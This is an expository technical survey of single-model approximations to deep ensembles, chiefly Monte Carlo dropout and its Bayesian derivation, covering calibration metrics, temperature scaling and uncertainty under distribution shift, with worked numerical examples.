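# Single-model approximations to ensembles and their calibration under distribution shift

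## Ensembles, calibration and distribution shift

A deep ensemble is a group of neural networks trained separately on the same task and data, each starting from different random weights. To make a prediction, the user runs all of them on the same input and averages the probabilities they give to the possible answers. The average is usually more accurate than a single network's prediction, and its probabilities are usually more trustworthy, especially on inputs unlike the training data. However, five networks need roughly five times the computation and storage of one. Single-model approximations are meant to give the same benefit with one network. Most produce several slightly different predictors from largely shared weights, while others train one network to copy an ensemble's output.

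Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed deep ensembles as a way of estimating uncertainty. Engineers had long combined networks to raise accuracy, but the paper made the new claim that simply averaging the networks' predictions also yields good probabilities. At the time, most work on uncertainty estimation used Bayesian neural networks, which learn a probability distribution over the weights instead of one setting of them. A survey by Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, still treats deep ensembles as the de facto gold standard, with some reservations discussed below.

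### From one network to several

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p(class k | x) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The result is the network's predictive distribution for the input x. The class with the largest probability is the prediction, and that probability is the confidence. The formula doesn't guarantee that predictions with confidence 0.9 are right 90% of the time. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) explains how confidence and accuracy can diverge. Once a large network classifies almost every training example correctly, it can still lower its training loss by pushing its probabilities closer to 1. In one of their runs, the test error fell from 29% to 27% late in training while the test probabilities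 got worse. Gillis and Trappenberg note that newer architectures are often better calibrated from the start.

The recipe for a deep ensemble leaves this training procedure almost untouched. Each of M networks starts from its own random weights and goes through the whole training set in its own random order. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tried the older technique of bagging, in which every network trains on a random resample of the data, and found that it made results worse. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and neural networks do better with more data. (Their recipe had an optional extra, training on slightly perturbed inputs, which helped on some datasets only.) The ensemble's prediction is the plain average of the members' probabilities:

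p(y | x) = (1/M) Σₘ pₘ(y | x)

They used five networks by default (M = 5). On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, one network misclassified 22.2% of the test images, five together 19.1% and ten together 18.7%. Five members therefore gave nearly nine tenths of the gain from ten. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested up to 50 members on a smaller dataset and also found that five gave most of the benefit.

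An ensemble's confidence cannot exceed the average confidence of its members, and it is lower when they disagree about the most likely class. Suppose an image belongs to class A or class B, and three members give class A the probabilities 0.95, 0.90 and 0.15. The ensemble averages these and predicts A with confidence 0.67. The members' own confidences are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 (the third favours B), which average 0.90, so the disagreement lowers the confidence by 0.23. This is useful when the members are overconfident, but if they are already well calibrated, averaging can leave the ensemble underconfident.

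The same numbers give a measure of how far the members differ. The entropy of a distribution, H(p) = −Σ p ln p, is zero when all the probability sits on one class and largest when it is spread evenly; with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The averaged prediction has an entropy of 0.637 nats. The three members have entropies of 0.199, 0.325 and 0.423, on average 0.315. The difference is the mutual information:

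MI = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) = 0.637 − 0.315 = 0.321 (from unrounded values)

where p̄ is the averaged prediction. Three identical members that all gave class A 0.67 would produce exactly the same averaged prediction, with the same entropy, and a mutual information of zero. Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, use the usual reading of these terms. The members' average entropy stands for aleatoric uncertainty, the noise that more data would not remove, and the mutual information stands for epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge. Some papers report the same quantity as the Jensen-Shannon divergence, since it also equals the average Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another) between each member and the mean.

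Gillis and Trappenberg warn that this split is a modelling convention and depends on the chosen model. This matters for single-model approximations because low mutual information may mean that the training data determine the answer, or merely that the members are too similar for their predictions to differ.

A cruder measure is disagreement, the share of inputs on which two members predict different classes. In the example, the third member disagrees with the first two, which agree with each other. Disagreement ignores the predicted probabilities, so if one member gives a class a probability of 0.95 and another gives it 0.55, they count as agreeing completely.

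### Scoring the probabilities

Calibration means that stated confidence matches how often the model is right. Of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. With finite data there are never enough predictions at exactly one confidence, so researchers sort them into bins and compare averages. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the weighted gap:

ECE = Σₛ (|Bₛ| / n) × |acc(Bₛ) − conf(Bₛ)|

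Here Bₛ is the set of predictions in bin s, acc is the share of them that are correct, conf is their mean confidence and n is the total number of predictions. If one bin holds 600 predictions with a mean confidence of 0.95 and 90% are correct, and another holds 400 with a mean confidence of 0.70 and 70% are correct, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.03. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins and found values between 0.04 and 0.10 for most of their networks before any correction. The choice of bins affects the result, and overconfidence and underconfidence within one bin cancel out.

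Two other scores need no bins. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) looks only at the probability of the true class, and the Brier score compares the whole predictive distribution with the true answer:

NLL = −(1/n) Σᵢ ln p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Brier = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₖ (p(k | xᵢ) − tᵢₖ)²

where tᵢₖ is 1 if k is the true class of example i and 0 otherwise. Lower is better for both. Some authors divide the Brier score by the number of classes, which makes published figures look wildly different. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues report 0.000317 for one network on ImageNet, and this is 0.317 on the undivided scale. Ovadia and colleagues print the divided formula, but their ImageNet values run from about 0.5 to 0.9, which is possible only without the division.

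NLL and the Brier score are proper scoring rules, meaning that the expected score is best when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones, and any other prediction does worse on average. ECE lacks this property. On a test set with ten equally common classes, a program that ignores the image and always gives each class a probability of 0.1 is right 10% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated and its ECE is zero. A single network trained for *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) classified 94% of such a test set correctly and had an ECE of 0.034. The program therefore has a better ECE than the network, even though its NLL is much worse (ln 10 = 2.303, against 0.237).

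Ovadia and colleagues write the Brier score as the uncertainty in the labels, plus a calibration term called reliability, minus a term called resolution, which grows as predictions for different inputs move away from the overall class frequencies. A model that always predicts those frequencies is perfectly calibrated, with a reliability term of zero, but its resolution is also zero. A better Brier score or NLL does not necessarily mean better calibration, because a gain in accuracy alone can improve either score. NLL can also depend heavily on a few examples whose true class received almost no probability, while the Brier score is insensitive to the probabilities of rare events. Papers therefore tend to report several measures.

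An ensemble's Brier score and NLL are never worse than the average of its members' scores. In the three-member example, the ensemble's Brier score is 0.222 if A is the true class and 0.889 if B is, while the members' average scores are 0.490 and 1.157. The ensemble is better by 0.268 in both cases. This difference is the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over the two classes, so there is no improvement when the members agree perfectly. Averaging can make ECE worse, however, because it may lower a confidence that was already right.

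### Temperature scaling

There is a much cheaper way to repair a network's confidence. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one positive number T before the softmax:

p(class k | x) = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A temperature T above 1 spreads the probabilities out, and a T below 1 sharpens them. With two classes, T = 2 turns a confidence of 0.95 into 0.81. The classes stay in the same order, so accuracy does not change. Practitioners choose T after training by minimising the NLL on held-out data, which takes a fraction of a second. Guo and colleagues used this method to reduce the ECE of a 110-layer network on the image dataset CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%.

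This makes temperature scaling an awkward competitor for ensembles. Gillis and Trappenberg cite Ashukha and colleagues, who show that the usual scores on in-distribution data overstate the gains from ensembles unless each method's temperature is tuned first. They also cite Rahaman and Thiery, who find that the ensembles' advantage shrinks once the members are properly calibrated. Comparing an ensemble with a single network that has not been temperature-scaled is therefore a fairly weak test.

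Temperature scaling uses a single number, T, for all inputs, and fitting it assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the held-out data. An ensemble lowers its confidence more on inputs where its members disagree more. This difference may hardly matter on familiar data, but a fitted temperature doesn't adjust when the inputs change. Ovadia and colleagues found that temperature scaling becomes less well calibrated than ensembles as the change grows.

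### Two kinds of unfamiliar input

Distribution shift is any difference between the training data and the data a model meets in use. Ovadia and colleagues separate two cases that call for different measurements. In the first, the input has changed but its true label is still one of the classes the model knows, as with a blurred photograph of a dog. Predictions can still be marked right or wrong, so accuracy, ECE, NLL and the Brier score all still apply. Ideally, confidence falls as much as accuracy does. Blørstad and colleagues create this kind of shift in tabular data by keeping the most extreme values of two important features out of the training set and testing on them.

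In the second case, the input comes from outside the training domain and belongs to a class the model has never seen. This literature usually calls these inputs out-of-distribution (OOD), though some papers use the term for both cases. A classifier of animals and vehicles, for example, has no correct answer for a photograph of a house number. Every prediction is wrong, and calibration in the ordinary sense is undefined. Researchers can still test whether the model is less certain on such inputs than on familiar ones. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained ensembles on handwritten digits and tested them on images of letters. The entropy of the predictions on letters rose as they added members, and the members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

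Later papers turn this into a detection task. They mix familiar and OOD inputs, rank them by an uncertainty score such as entropy, and measure how well the ranking separates the two groups. The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a random OOD input ranks as more uncertain than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Zamyatin and colleagues also report AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, and FPR95, the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the inputs the detector is meant to find. Because all three depend only on the order of the scores, a model whose confidences are far too high everywhere can still do well on them, so a good detection score is not evidence of calibration.

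The standard test sets for shifted inputs with known labels come from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption to the ImageNet validation images, in four groups: noise, blur, weather (such as fog and frost) and digital damage (such as heavy JPEG compression). Each kind has five levels of severity, which makes 75 versions of the test set. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C do the same for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small images in ten and a hundred classes respectively. Models should not train on the corruptions, since the aim is to test them on kinds of damage that were absent from training. Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four further corruptions for tuning, but some papers include one or all of these in the test, so the count varies between 15 and 19.

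Distribution shift can severely affect a single network. At severity 5 of CIFAR-10-C, the accuracy of the network that Zamyatin and colleagues trained fell from 94% to 56%, its ECE rose from 0.034 to 0.323, and its NLL rose from 0.237 to 2.545. Although the network still classified more than half of the images correctly, its NLL was worse than the 2.303 it would have scored by giving every class a probability of 0.1.

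At severity 5, an image may also no longer show what its label says. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for steering image representations, excludes this level of ImageNet-C because the corruption often hides the object. Even a perfect model would have to be unsure about such images. The corruptions are also artificial, and a method that handles synthetic fog well may do less well on images from a new hospital or camera.

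### Why separate training helps

Random starting weights are enough to make ensemble members differ, even though the members see the same data and minimise the same loss. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) gave what has become the standard explanation. The training loss, as a function of the weights, has many low regions, and the random start largely decides which one a network ends up in. Networks in different regions can be equally accurate and still compute different functions, which make different mistakes. Small changes around one trained network mostly give variants of the same function, and averaging near-identical predictions does little to reduce overconfidence.

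To test this, they trained networks of three sizes on CIFAR-10 and compared separate runs with checkpoints saved during a single run and with perturbed copies of one trained network. They made the copies by moving the weights in random directions, by dropout (switching off units at random), or by drawing weights from a Gaussian distribution fitted to the weights from the last part of training. They tried two versions of the Gaussian, one that varies each weight independently and one that varies the weights along a few main directions.

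Separately trained networks had weight vectors with a cosine similarity near zero, and they disagreed on many predictions. Checkpoints from one run had similar weights and made similar predictions. Fort and colleagues mapped the predictions in two dimensions using t-SNE, a technique that places similar items close together. Each run formed its own cluster, and the perturbed copies stayed in the cluster of the network they came from, even when their weights had moved a long way. Distance between weights is therefore a poor guide to whether two ensemble members make different predictions.

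A network can disagree with a good one simply by being inaccurate, so Fort and colleagues divided each network's disagreement with a reference network by the network's own error rate and plotted the result against accuracy. Separate training runs offered a better combination of accuracy and diversity than any of the perturbation methods. The gap was wider on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, and wider for stronger networks. Separate runs still fell well short of the theoretical limit, at which the networks' errors would be unrelated.

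They also measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence among five samples of each method. On CIFAR-10-C the advantage of separate runs grew with the severity of the corruption. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs that often serves as the OOD test for CIFAR-10, the value was 0.384 for separate runs. Random directions gave 0.155, checkpoints of one run 0.153, the Gaussian with a few main directions 0.087 and the independent Gaussian 0.034. (The formula in the paper sums over the members where others take the mean, so it is safer to compare these values with each other than with those of other papers.)

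The valleys can be connected, though. A straight line between two trained networks crosses a region of high loss, but earlier work had found curved paths along which the loss stays low, and Fort and colleagues reproduced this. The predictions change along such a path even though the loss does not. The difference between the functions is what matters, whether or not a barrier separates them. Local perturbations can also help, since sampling around every member of an ensemble improved on the ensemble alone. The study shows that separate runs are both more diverse and better under shift, but it does not prove that diversity causes the improvement. An ensemble also has M times as many weights as one network, which could itself affect the results.

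### What M members cost

An ensemble of M networks requires M full training runs. These can run in parallel, so training need not take longer, but the total computation is M times as large. The ensemble also has to keep M sets of weights in memory, and at inference each prediction requires M forward passes. Which of these requirements matters most depends on the use. Even a second training run may be infeasible for a very large model, whereas a phone has limited memory and a real-time system has little time for inference.

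In 2016, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggested reducing the resources an ensemble needs by distilling it into a simpler model or letting its members share parameters. Later methods save different resources, as this table roughly shows.

| Method | Training | Weights to store | Work per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | M full runs | M networks | M passes |
| Random dropout masks | One run | One network | M passes |
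| Shared weights with small changes per member | One run, sometimes a longer one | Slightly more than one network | M members' work, in one batch |
| Subnetworks trained side by side | One run | About one network | One pass in most designs |
| Distillation | M full runs, then one more | One network | One pass |
| Adapters on a pretrained model | M small sets of weights | One network plus M small sets | About M passes |

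Single-model approximations thus differ in which resources they save compared with an ensemble. Dropout needs no extra training or storage, but Ovadia and colleagues list its computation per prediction as the same as an ensemble's for the same number of samples. Distillation reduces the computation per prediction to that of one network, but the whole ensemble must be trained first.

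## Monte Carlo dropout: averaging over random masks

Srivastava and colleagues proposed dropout in 2014 as a way to stop neural networks from overfitting with little extra computation. For each training example, the procedure draws a new random mask, which sets some of the network's units to zero, and then updates the weights as usual. It keeps each unit with probability p, so the dropout rate is 1 − p, and divides the values of the remaining units by p so that the next layer receives the same total on average. After training, ordinary dropout uses all the units to make a single deterministic prediction.

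Monte Carlo dropout keeps the masks on after training. The user runs the same input through the network T times, each time with a new random mask zₜ, and averages the predicted probabilities:

p(y | x) ≈ (1/T) Σₜ p(y | x, zₜ)

Each masked version of the network acts as an ensemble member, so entropy and mutual information measure the network's uncertainty as they do for an ensemble. *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration* (2025) also divides the entropy by the logarithm of the number of classes to scale it from 0 to 1. A network that already uses dropout needs no retraining to produce these estimates.

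Suppose three hidden units contribute 1.0, 0.6 and −0.4 to an output, and the keep probability is 0.5. Each surviving contribution doubles, and there are eight equally likely masks. If the output is the logit of class A against class B, the passes can give these results:

| Contributions kept | Output | Probability of class A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.77 |
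| −0.4 | −0.8 | 0.31 |
| 1.0 and 0.6 | 3.2 | 0.96 |
| 1.0 and −0.4 | 1.2 | 0.77 |
| 0.6 and −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| All three | 2.4 | 0.92 |

The outputs have a mean of 1.2, the same as the network without masks, and a variance of 1.52. For contributions cᵢ the general formula is

Var = ((1 − p) / p) Σᵢ cᵢ²

and with p = 0.5 this is 1.00 + 0.36 + 0.16. The single deterministic pass gives class A a probability of 0.77, while the average over masks is 0.71, so Monte Carlo dropout lowers the confidence here much as an ensemble would. The mutual information is 0.114 nats.

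In practice, T is limited. With five passes, the average probability in this example would have a standard error of about 0.09, and with 100 passes about 0.02. Gal and Ghahramani (2016), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, used 1,000 passes to draw smooth plots and found that ten gave a reasonable estimate of the mean. *TrustMix* (2026) uses five passes with pretrained models under distribution shift.

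### The Bayesian derivation

People had averaged masked networks before 2016. Gal and Ghahramani's contribution was to derive the average from Bayesian inference, and with it an interpretation of the spread. In a Bayesian neural network, a prior distribution p(ω) describes which weights ω are plausible before training. The data X, Y turn it into a posterior distribution, and a prediction averages over all the weights that the posterior allows:

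p(y | x, X, Y) = ∫ p(y | x, ω) p(ω | X, Y) dω

This integral is out of reach for a network of useful size. Variational inference therefore replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q(ω) and adjusts q until its Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the posterior is as small as possible. Gal and Ghahramani chose a q that reproduces dropout. For layer i,

Wᵢ = Mᵢ · diag(zᵢ), with each zᵢⱼ drawn from Bernoulli(pᵢ)

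Mᵢ is a trained weight matrix. Each zᵢⱼ is 1 with probability pᵢ and 0 otherwise. A value of 0 zeroes column j of the matrix, so unit j of the previous layer contributes nothing. Drawing weights from q is therefore the same as drawing a dropout mask.

Up to a constant, minimising the divergence means minimising

−Σₙ ∫ q(ω) log p(yₙ | xₙ, ω) dω + KL(q(ω) || p(ω))

The sum measures how badly the network fits the data, averaged over masks. Drawing one mask per example gives a noisy estimate of each integral that is correct on average, and dropout training already does exactly this. The last term keeps q close to the prior. For a Gaussian prior on the weights, Gal and Ghahramani approximate it by (pᵢl²/2)‖Mᵢ‖² for each layer, plus a similar term for the biases. The length-scale l sets how small the prior expects the weights to be. A penalty on squared weights is the familiar weight decay, which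 most training recipes include anyway. If τ is the precision of the observation noise (one divided by its variance) and N the number of examples, the matching weight-decay coefficient is

λ = p l² / (2Nτ)

Ordinary training with dropout and weight decay therefore already minimises this approximate objective. For a regression task with a single output, the T predictions ŷₜ then give the predictive variance

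Var(y | x) ≈ 1/τ + (1/T) Σₜ ŷₜ² − ((1/T) Σₜ ŷₜ)²

The term 1/τ is the noise variance, which represents aleatoric uncertainty, and the remaining variance is the variance among the passes, which represents epistemic uncertainty. If the output in the example were a regression prediction with a noise variance of 0.25, the total variance would be 1.77. With a single fixed τ, the noise variance is the same for every input. *TrustMix* instead trains a second output to predict the noise variance for each input, and adds the average predicted variance to the variance among the passes.

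Of the approximations in these steps, replacing the posterior by q matters most, because no amount of sampling corrects a poor choice of q. The errors from drawing one mask per example and from using only T passes average out with more sampling. The variance formula keeps only the mean and spread of a distribution that may have many peaks.

The prior term is also technically flawed because its KL divergence is undefined, as Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018) point out in *Variational Bayesian dropout*. Dropout's q puts all its probability on a finite set of points, to which a Gaussian prior assigns zero probability. Gal and Ghahramani had replaced each point with a very narrow Gaussian to avoid this, and Gal's thesis offered an alternative in which the prior covers only a grid of numbers. Hron and colleagues proved that both repairs lead to the same objective in the limit, after subtracting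 a constant that grows without bound. The gradients for the weights are unaffected, so training doesn't change. However, the objective no longer gives a bound on the probability of the data under the model, which Bayesians often use to choose a model's settings. Hron and colleagues suggest that this may be why users have to tune dropout's prior settings on validation data.

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) make a more sweeping criticism in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*. They fitted a regression model with ten weights, for which dropout can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different functions. None of these was the true function, so dropout gave it a probability of zero. This objection is weak in itself, since a deep ensemble of five networks also consists of five points, none of which will match the true function exactly. Their stronger objection is that training picks a single set of weights, and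 every other point in q is a copy of it with some entries replaced by zero. The masking therefore determines where those copies lie, and their locations give no information about which other functions would fit the data. In a deep ensemble, by contrast, each member has fitted the data separately. Fort and colleagues' finding that dropout samples stay close to the original network's function is consistent with this objection.

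The resulting numbers may still be useful. On ten standard regression datasets, Gal and Ghahramani obtained better test log-likelihoods than two established methods for Bayesian networks, although the test examples came from random splits of the same data. They also tried a simple kind of shift, rotating an image of the digit 1 in twelve steps. The network classified the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. For the images in the middle, the probabilities from 100 passes were spread over nearly the whole range, which is sensible for an ambiguous shape. They tested only one digit this way and did not report a calibration score.

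### Uncertainty that does not shrink with data

Epistemic uncertainty should fall with more data. In the example with three hidden units, the variance depends only on the units' contributions and the dropout rate, so with the same weights and rate it is 1.52 whether the network learned from ten examples or a million.

Ian Osband warned about the dangers of dropout in 2016, and Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer turned the objection into a short lemma in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). If the loss is an average over the data, and the dropout rate and regulariser are fixed, then copying every example a thousand times doesn't change the loss function. The best weights and the spread of the predictions therefore stay the same too. This means an agent that explores by trial and error can't use dropout to distinguish an outcome it has observed once from one it has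 observed a thousand times. Osband and colleagues call the lemma "somewhat contrived", since real data rarely consist of exact copies, but the problem isn't limited to that case.

Dropout's uncertainty can fail to vanish as the number of examples N grows, even when the weight decay λ falls with N as the derivation requires. The lemma keeps λ fixed, as *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) points out in a footnote, but linear regression shows that correcting this is not enough. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's 2016 doctoral thesis, solves that case exactly. The problem appears in a model with one weight whose true value is 2, where every training input is 1 and the noise and prior variances are both 1. Exact Bayesian inference gives the weight a standard deviation of 1/√(N + 1), which is 0.30 after ten examples and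 0.001 after a million. With dropout at p = 0.5 and the prior term scaled correctly, the trained parameter approaches 2, so a random mask sets the weight to either 2 or 0. Its standard deviation is still 1 after a million examples. Its mean is 1, half the true value, so the fixed dropout rate also makes the prediction worse.

A large network can have a lower variance under dropout than a single weight because it can spread an output over many units. If 300 units contribute 0.004 each, the sum is still 1.2, but the variance at p = 0.5 is only 0.0048. Dropout training favours solutions with lower variance, so more training can reduce the spread even at a fixed dropout rate. But the spread depends on the network's width and on how it divides the output among its units, and neither measures how much evidence the network was trained on.

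### Learning the dropout rate

The better reply is to learn the dropout rate from the data. In the linear case, *Deep Insights* shows that the best keep probability tends to 1 as N grows, so dropout vanishes and the distribution over weights shrinks to a single point, as it should. *Concrete Dropout* (Gal, Hron and Kendall, 2017) turned this idea into a method for deep networks.

Write r = 1 − p for the dropout rate of a layer. Once r can change, the prior term contains a part that ordinary dropout could ignore as a constant:

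KL ≈ (l²(1 − r)/2) ‖M‖² − K H(r), with H(r) = −r log r − (1 − r) log(1 − r)

K is the number of inputs to the layer. The entropy H is largest at r = 0.5, so this part pulls the rate towards 0.5, more strongly in wide layers. The training loss divides the whole term by N, so with more data the pull weakens and the fit to the data pushes the rate down.

Gradient descent can't adjust r directly, because a mask of zeros and ones changes in jumps. Concrete dropout replaces each entry with a smooth approximation:

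z̃ = sigmoid((1/t) [log r − log(1 − r) + log u − log(1 − u)])

Here u is a random number between 0 and 1, and the network multiplies the unit by 1 − z̃. At the method's temperature, t = 0.1, most values of z̃ lie near 0 or 1, but they vary smoothly with r. The method takes about 20 lines of Python and adds negligible computation.

Gal and colleagues first tested the method on points from a noisy straight line, using a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units. With ten points, the learned dropout rates were near 0.5 in all layers. The rates and the epistemic uncertainty both fell as the dataset grew. With 10,000 points, the rates were still between 0.2 and 0.4, although that many points determine a line's two parameters very precisely. The learned rate seems to reflect the size of the dataset relative to the network, and modern networks are very large.

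On handwritten digits, concrete dropout matched the 98.6% accuracy of hand-tuned dropout. The learned dropout rates fell to zero in the first two layers but stayed above zero in the later ones. In a model that labels each pixel of a road scene, concrete dropout raised the overlap score from 67.2 with hand-tuned dropout to 67.4 and improved calibration. In regression, after a final adjustment of the noise estimate, the test log-likelihood improved clearly on some datasets (from −1.37 to −0.77 on yacht data) and got worse on others (from −2.82 to −3.12 on concrete strength). The main practical gain was that one training run could replace a search over dropout rates.

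Optimising the objective doesn't always pick a good dropout rate. *Deep Insights* reports experiments in which the objective and the test log-likelihood rose together for two settings of the noise precision. For another setting, a rate of 0.5 gave a better objective than no dropout but a worse test log-likelihood. Gal lists several possible explanations, including that the bound is too loose to compare rates. Osband and colleagues accept that concrete dropout improves the approximation in the limit of infinite data, but note that nothing guarantees how fast it improves or how close it comes to exact inference.

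The objection can therefore be answered in principle, but only partly in practice. None of the concrete dropout experiments used shifted test data, and there is reason to expect the method to help little there, because each layer's learned rate is a single number that stays the same for every input. It can correct the overall amount of spread but, much like a fitted temperature, it does not adjust to an unfamiliar input. Many users still don't learn the rate at all. *TrustMix*, for example, fixes it at 0.3 throughout.

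### Overconfidence between clusters of data

Foong and colleagues proved a limit on where dropout's uncertainty can be high. In a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units (which output max(0, a) for an input a) and no masks on the inputs, the uncertainty cannot be higher in a gap between two groups of training points than at the points themselves.

The proof is short. The variance of the output is

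Var[f(x)] = Σᵢ Var[wᵢ] · max(0, aᵢ(x))² + Var[b]

where b is the output bias, wᵢ is the randomly masked output weight of unit i, and aᵢ(x) is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The square of a rectified linear function is convex, meaning that its graph never bulges above a straight line between two of its points, and a sum of convex functions is convex too. The variance at any point between two inputs therefore cannot exceed the larger of the variances at those inputs. If the network is confident at both clusters, it has to be confident everywhere between them. Better training or a different prior cannot change this.

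Exact inference also gives a convex variance for linear regression, so convexity alone is not a defect. Foong and colleagues tested whether the same holds for neural networks, using two clusters of points in the plane. As references for the exact answer, they used a slow but accurate sampling method and the Gaussian process (a distribution over functions that allows exact calculation) that the network approaches as its width goes to infinity. Both references were much less certain in the gap between the clusters than near the data, while dropout was as confident in the gap as at the clusters.

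A second hidden layer removes the theoretical limit, because some setting of the weights will then match any continuous mean and variance function as closely as one likes. In practice, training did not find such settings. Across networks of increasing depth, dropout's standard deviation was often about a tenth of the exact value between the clusters and somewhat too large at them. When Foong and colleagues started training from weights that gave the right uncertainty between the clusters, training removed it. They conclude that the training objective is at least partly responsible.

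If dropout also masks the inputs, no depth is enough, because the variance cannot be small at two points whose predictions differ greatly. This fits a pattern that had puzzled Gal and colleagues, in which concrete dropout drove the input layer's dropout rate to practically zero on all their small regression datasets.

Foong and colleagues tested how well each model's uncertainty could guide the selection of training data from 11,934 measurements of naval propulsion. They started each model with five labelled points, then added 50 more one at a time, always choosing the point where the model's uncertainty was highest. The Gaussian process corresponding to a network with one hidden layer reached a test error of 0.04, against 0.12 with randomly chosen points. Dropout with one hidden layer did much worse than random selection, at 0.69 against 0.22, while dropout with three hidden layers did slightly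 better than random, at 0.38 against 0.43. The one-layer dropout network missed entire clusters of data because its uncertainty did not fall in clusters that had already been sampled heavily, which is the problem Osband described.

Later work found similar failures. *Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) compared dropout with a Gaussian process and a Bayesian network on simple regression tasks. Dropout was sometimes more certain away from the training data than near it, both in gaps between training points and outside their range. In an example from *NOMU* (2021), dropout made the opposite error, and the spread at every training point was over 100 times the noise level.

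These are mostly problems with few input dimensions, where Foong and colleagues consider their result most relevant. Few images lie between two training images in the geometric sense used in the proof. The variance formula still suggests what can go wrong under shift, because the variance depends on how strongly an input activates the units. Halving all three contributions in the earlier example reduces the variance from 1.52 to 0.38, however strange the input is. Uncertainty can also grow away from the data. When Gal and Ghahramani extrapolated measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide, the uncertainty of a ReLU network increased with distance from the data, while the uncertainty of a network with tanh units, whose outputs level off, stayed bounded.

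### What else can be randomised

Many users apply dropout only before the last layer instead of throughout the network, a practice the survey *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021) describes as common. This saves a lot of computation, because the earlier layers run once and only the last layer needs T passes. It also limits how the passes can differ, since they all start from the same features. If a corrupted image produces the same features as a familiar one, each mask gives the same prediction for both.

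DropConnect masks individual weights instead of units, so a unit can influence some units in the next layer and not others. This allows more varied combinations. With a single output, as in the three-unit example, masking a weight is the same as masking its unit. Gal and Ghahramani state that their derivation carries over to DropConnect and to multiplicative Gaussian noise, in which a random number with mean 1 and variance α multiplies each unit. In the example, setting α = (1 − p)/p gives the same mean and variance as ordinary dropout. However, Hron and colleagues showed that a popular prior for the Gaussian version generally leads to a posterior that is not a valid probability distribution, so Bayesian inference cannot explain that version's good results.

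In convolutional networks, neighbouring values within a channel (one feature map) carry much the same information, so masking single values has less effect than dropping whole channels. Stochastic depth skips entire blocks of layers, which works in networks whose shortcut connections carry the signal past the missing block. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) keeps skipping blocks at test time. It compares this method with Monte Carlo dropout for object detection on COCO-O, which shows familiar kinds of object in six unfamiliar styles. The two methods performed equally well under shift. On pictures of tattoos, one of the hardest styles, the detection score of the Faster R-CNN detector fell by about 76%. Its uncertainty, measured by entropy, rose from 0.796 to 1.569, as it should, but this doesn't show that confidence fell as far as accuracy. Some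 other detectors showed the same trend and still appeared overconfident.

Batch normalisation can provide randomness without masks. During training, it rescales a layer's values by the mean and variance of the current batch, which vary from batch to batch. A Monte Carlo version draws a different training batch for each pass at test time and uses its statistics. Larger batches have more stable statistics and so add less noise. The user's choice of batch size therefore partly determines the spread of the predictions, as the choice of a fixed dropout rate does.

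*Dirichlet-Based Monte Carlo Dropout for Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks* (2026) fits a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of class probabilities, to the outputs of the dropout passes and computes the uncertainty from its parameters. Its tests on tabular and image data include noisy and OOD inputs. The results suggest that the method can detect such shifts, but the paper lists performance on noisy data as something to improve.

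*Localising Dropout Variance in Twin Networks* (2025) is the most informative recent comparison under distribution shift. It compares dropout with an ensemble of five networks without dropout, measuring the rank correlation between each method's predicted variance and the size of its errors. A correlation of 1 would mean that the variance ranks the errors perfectly.

| Shift | Monte Carlo dropout | Ensemble of five |
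|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.449 | 0.834 |
| Moderate | 0.211 | 0.036 |
| Mild | 0.420 | 0.040 |

Under strong shift, the ensemble's disagreement predicted its errors far better than dropout's did. Under moderate and mild shift, the ensemble members had converged to nearly the same predictions, so their variance was almost uninformative, while dropout's masks still produced different predictions. The persistence that Osband criticised was therefore an advantage in these cases. Dropout was still not well calibrated, and its prediction intervals had a calibration error of 0.104 under strong shift and 0.130 under mild shift. A conformal adjustment, which rescales the intervals using held-out data, reduced these errors to 0.005 and 0.022. Like temperature scaling, this adjustment relies on held-out data that resemble the inputs the model will receive.

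## The 2019 benchmark of uncertainty under shift

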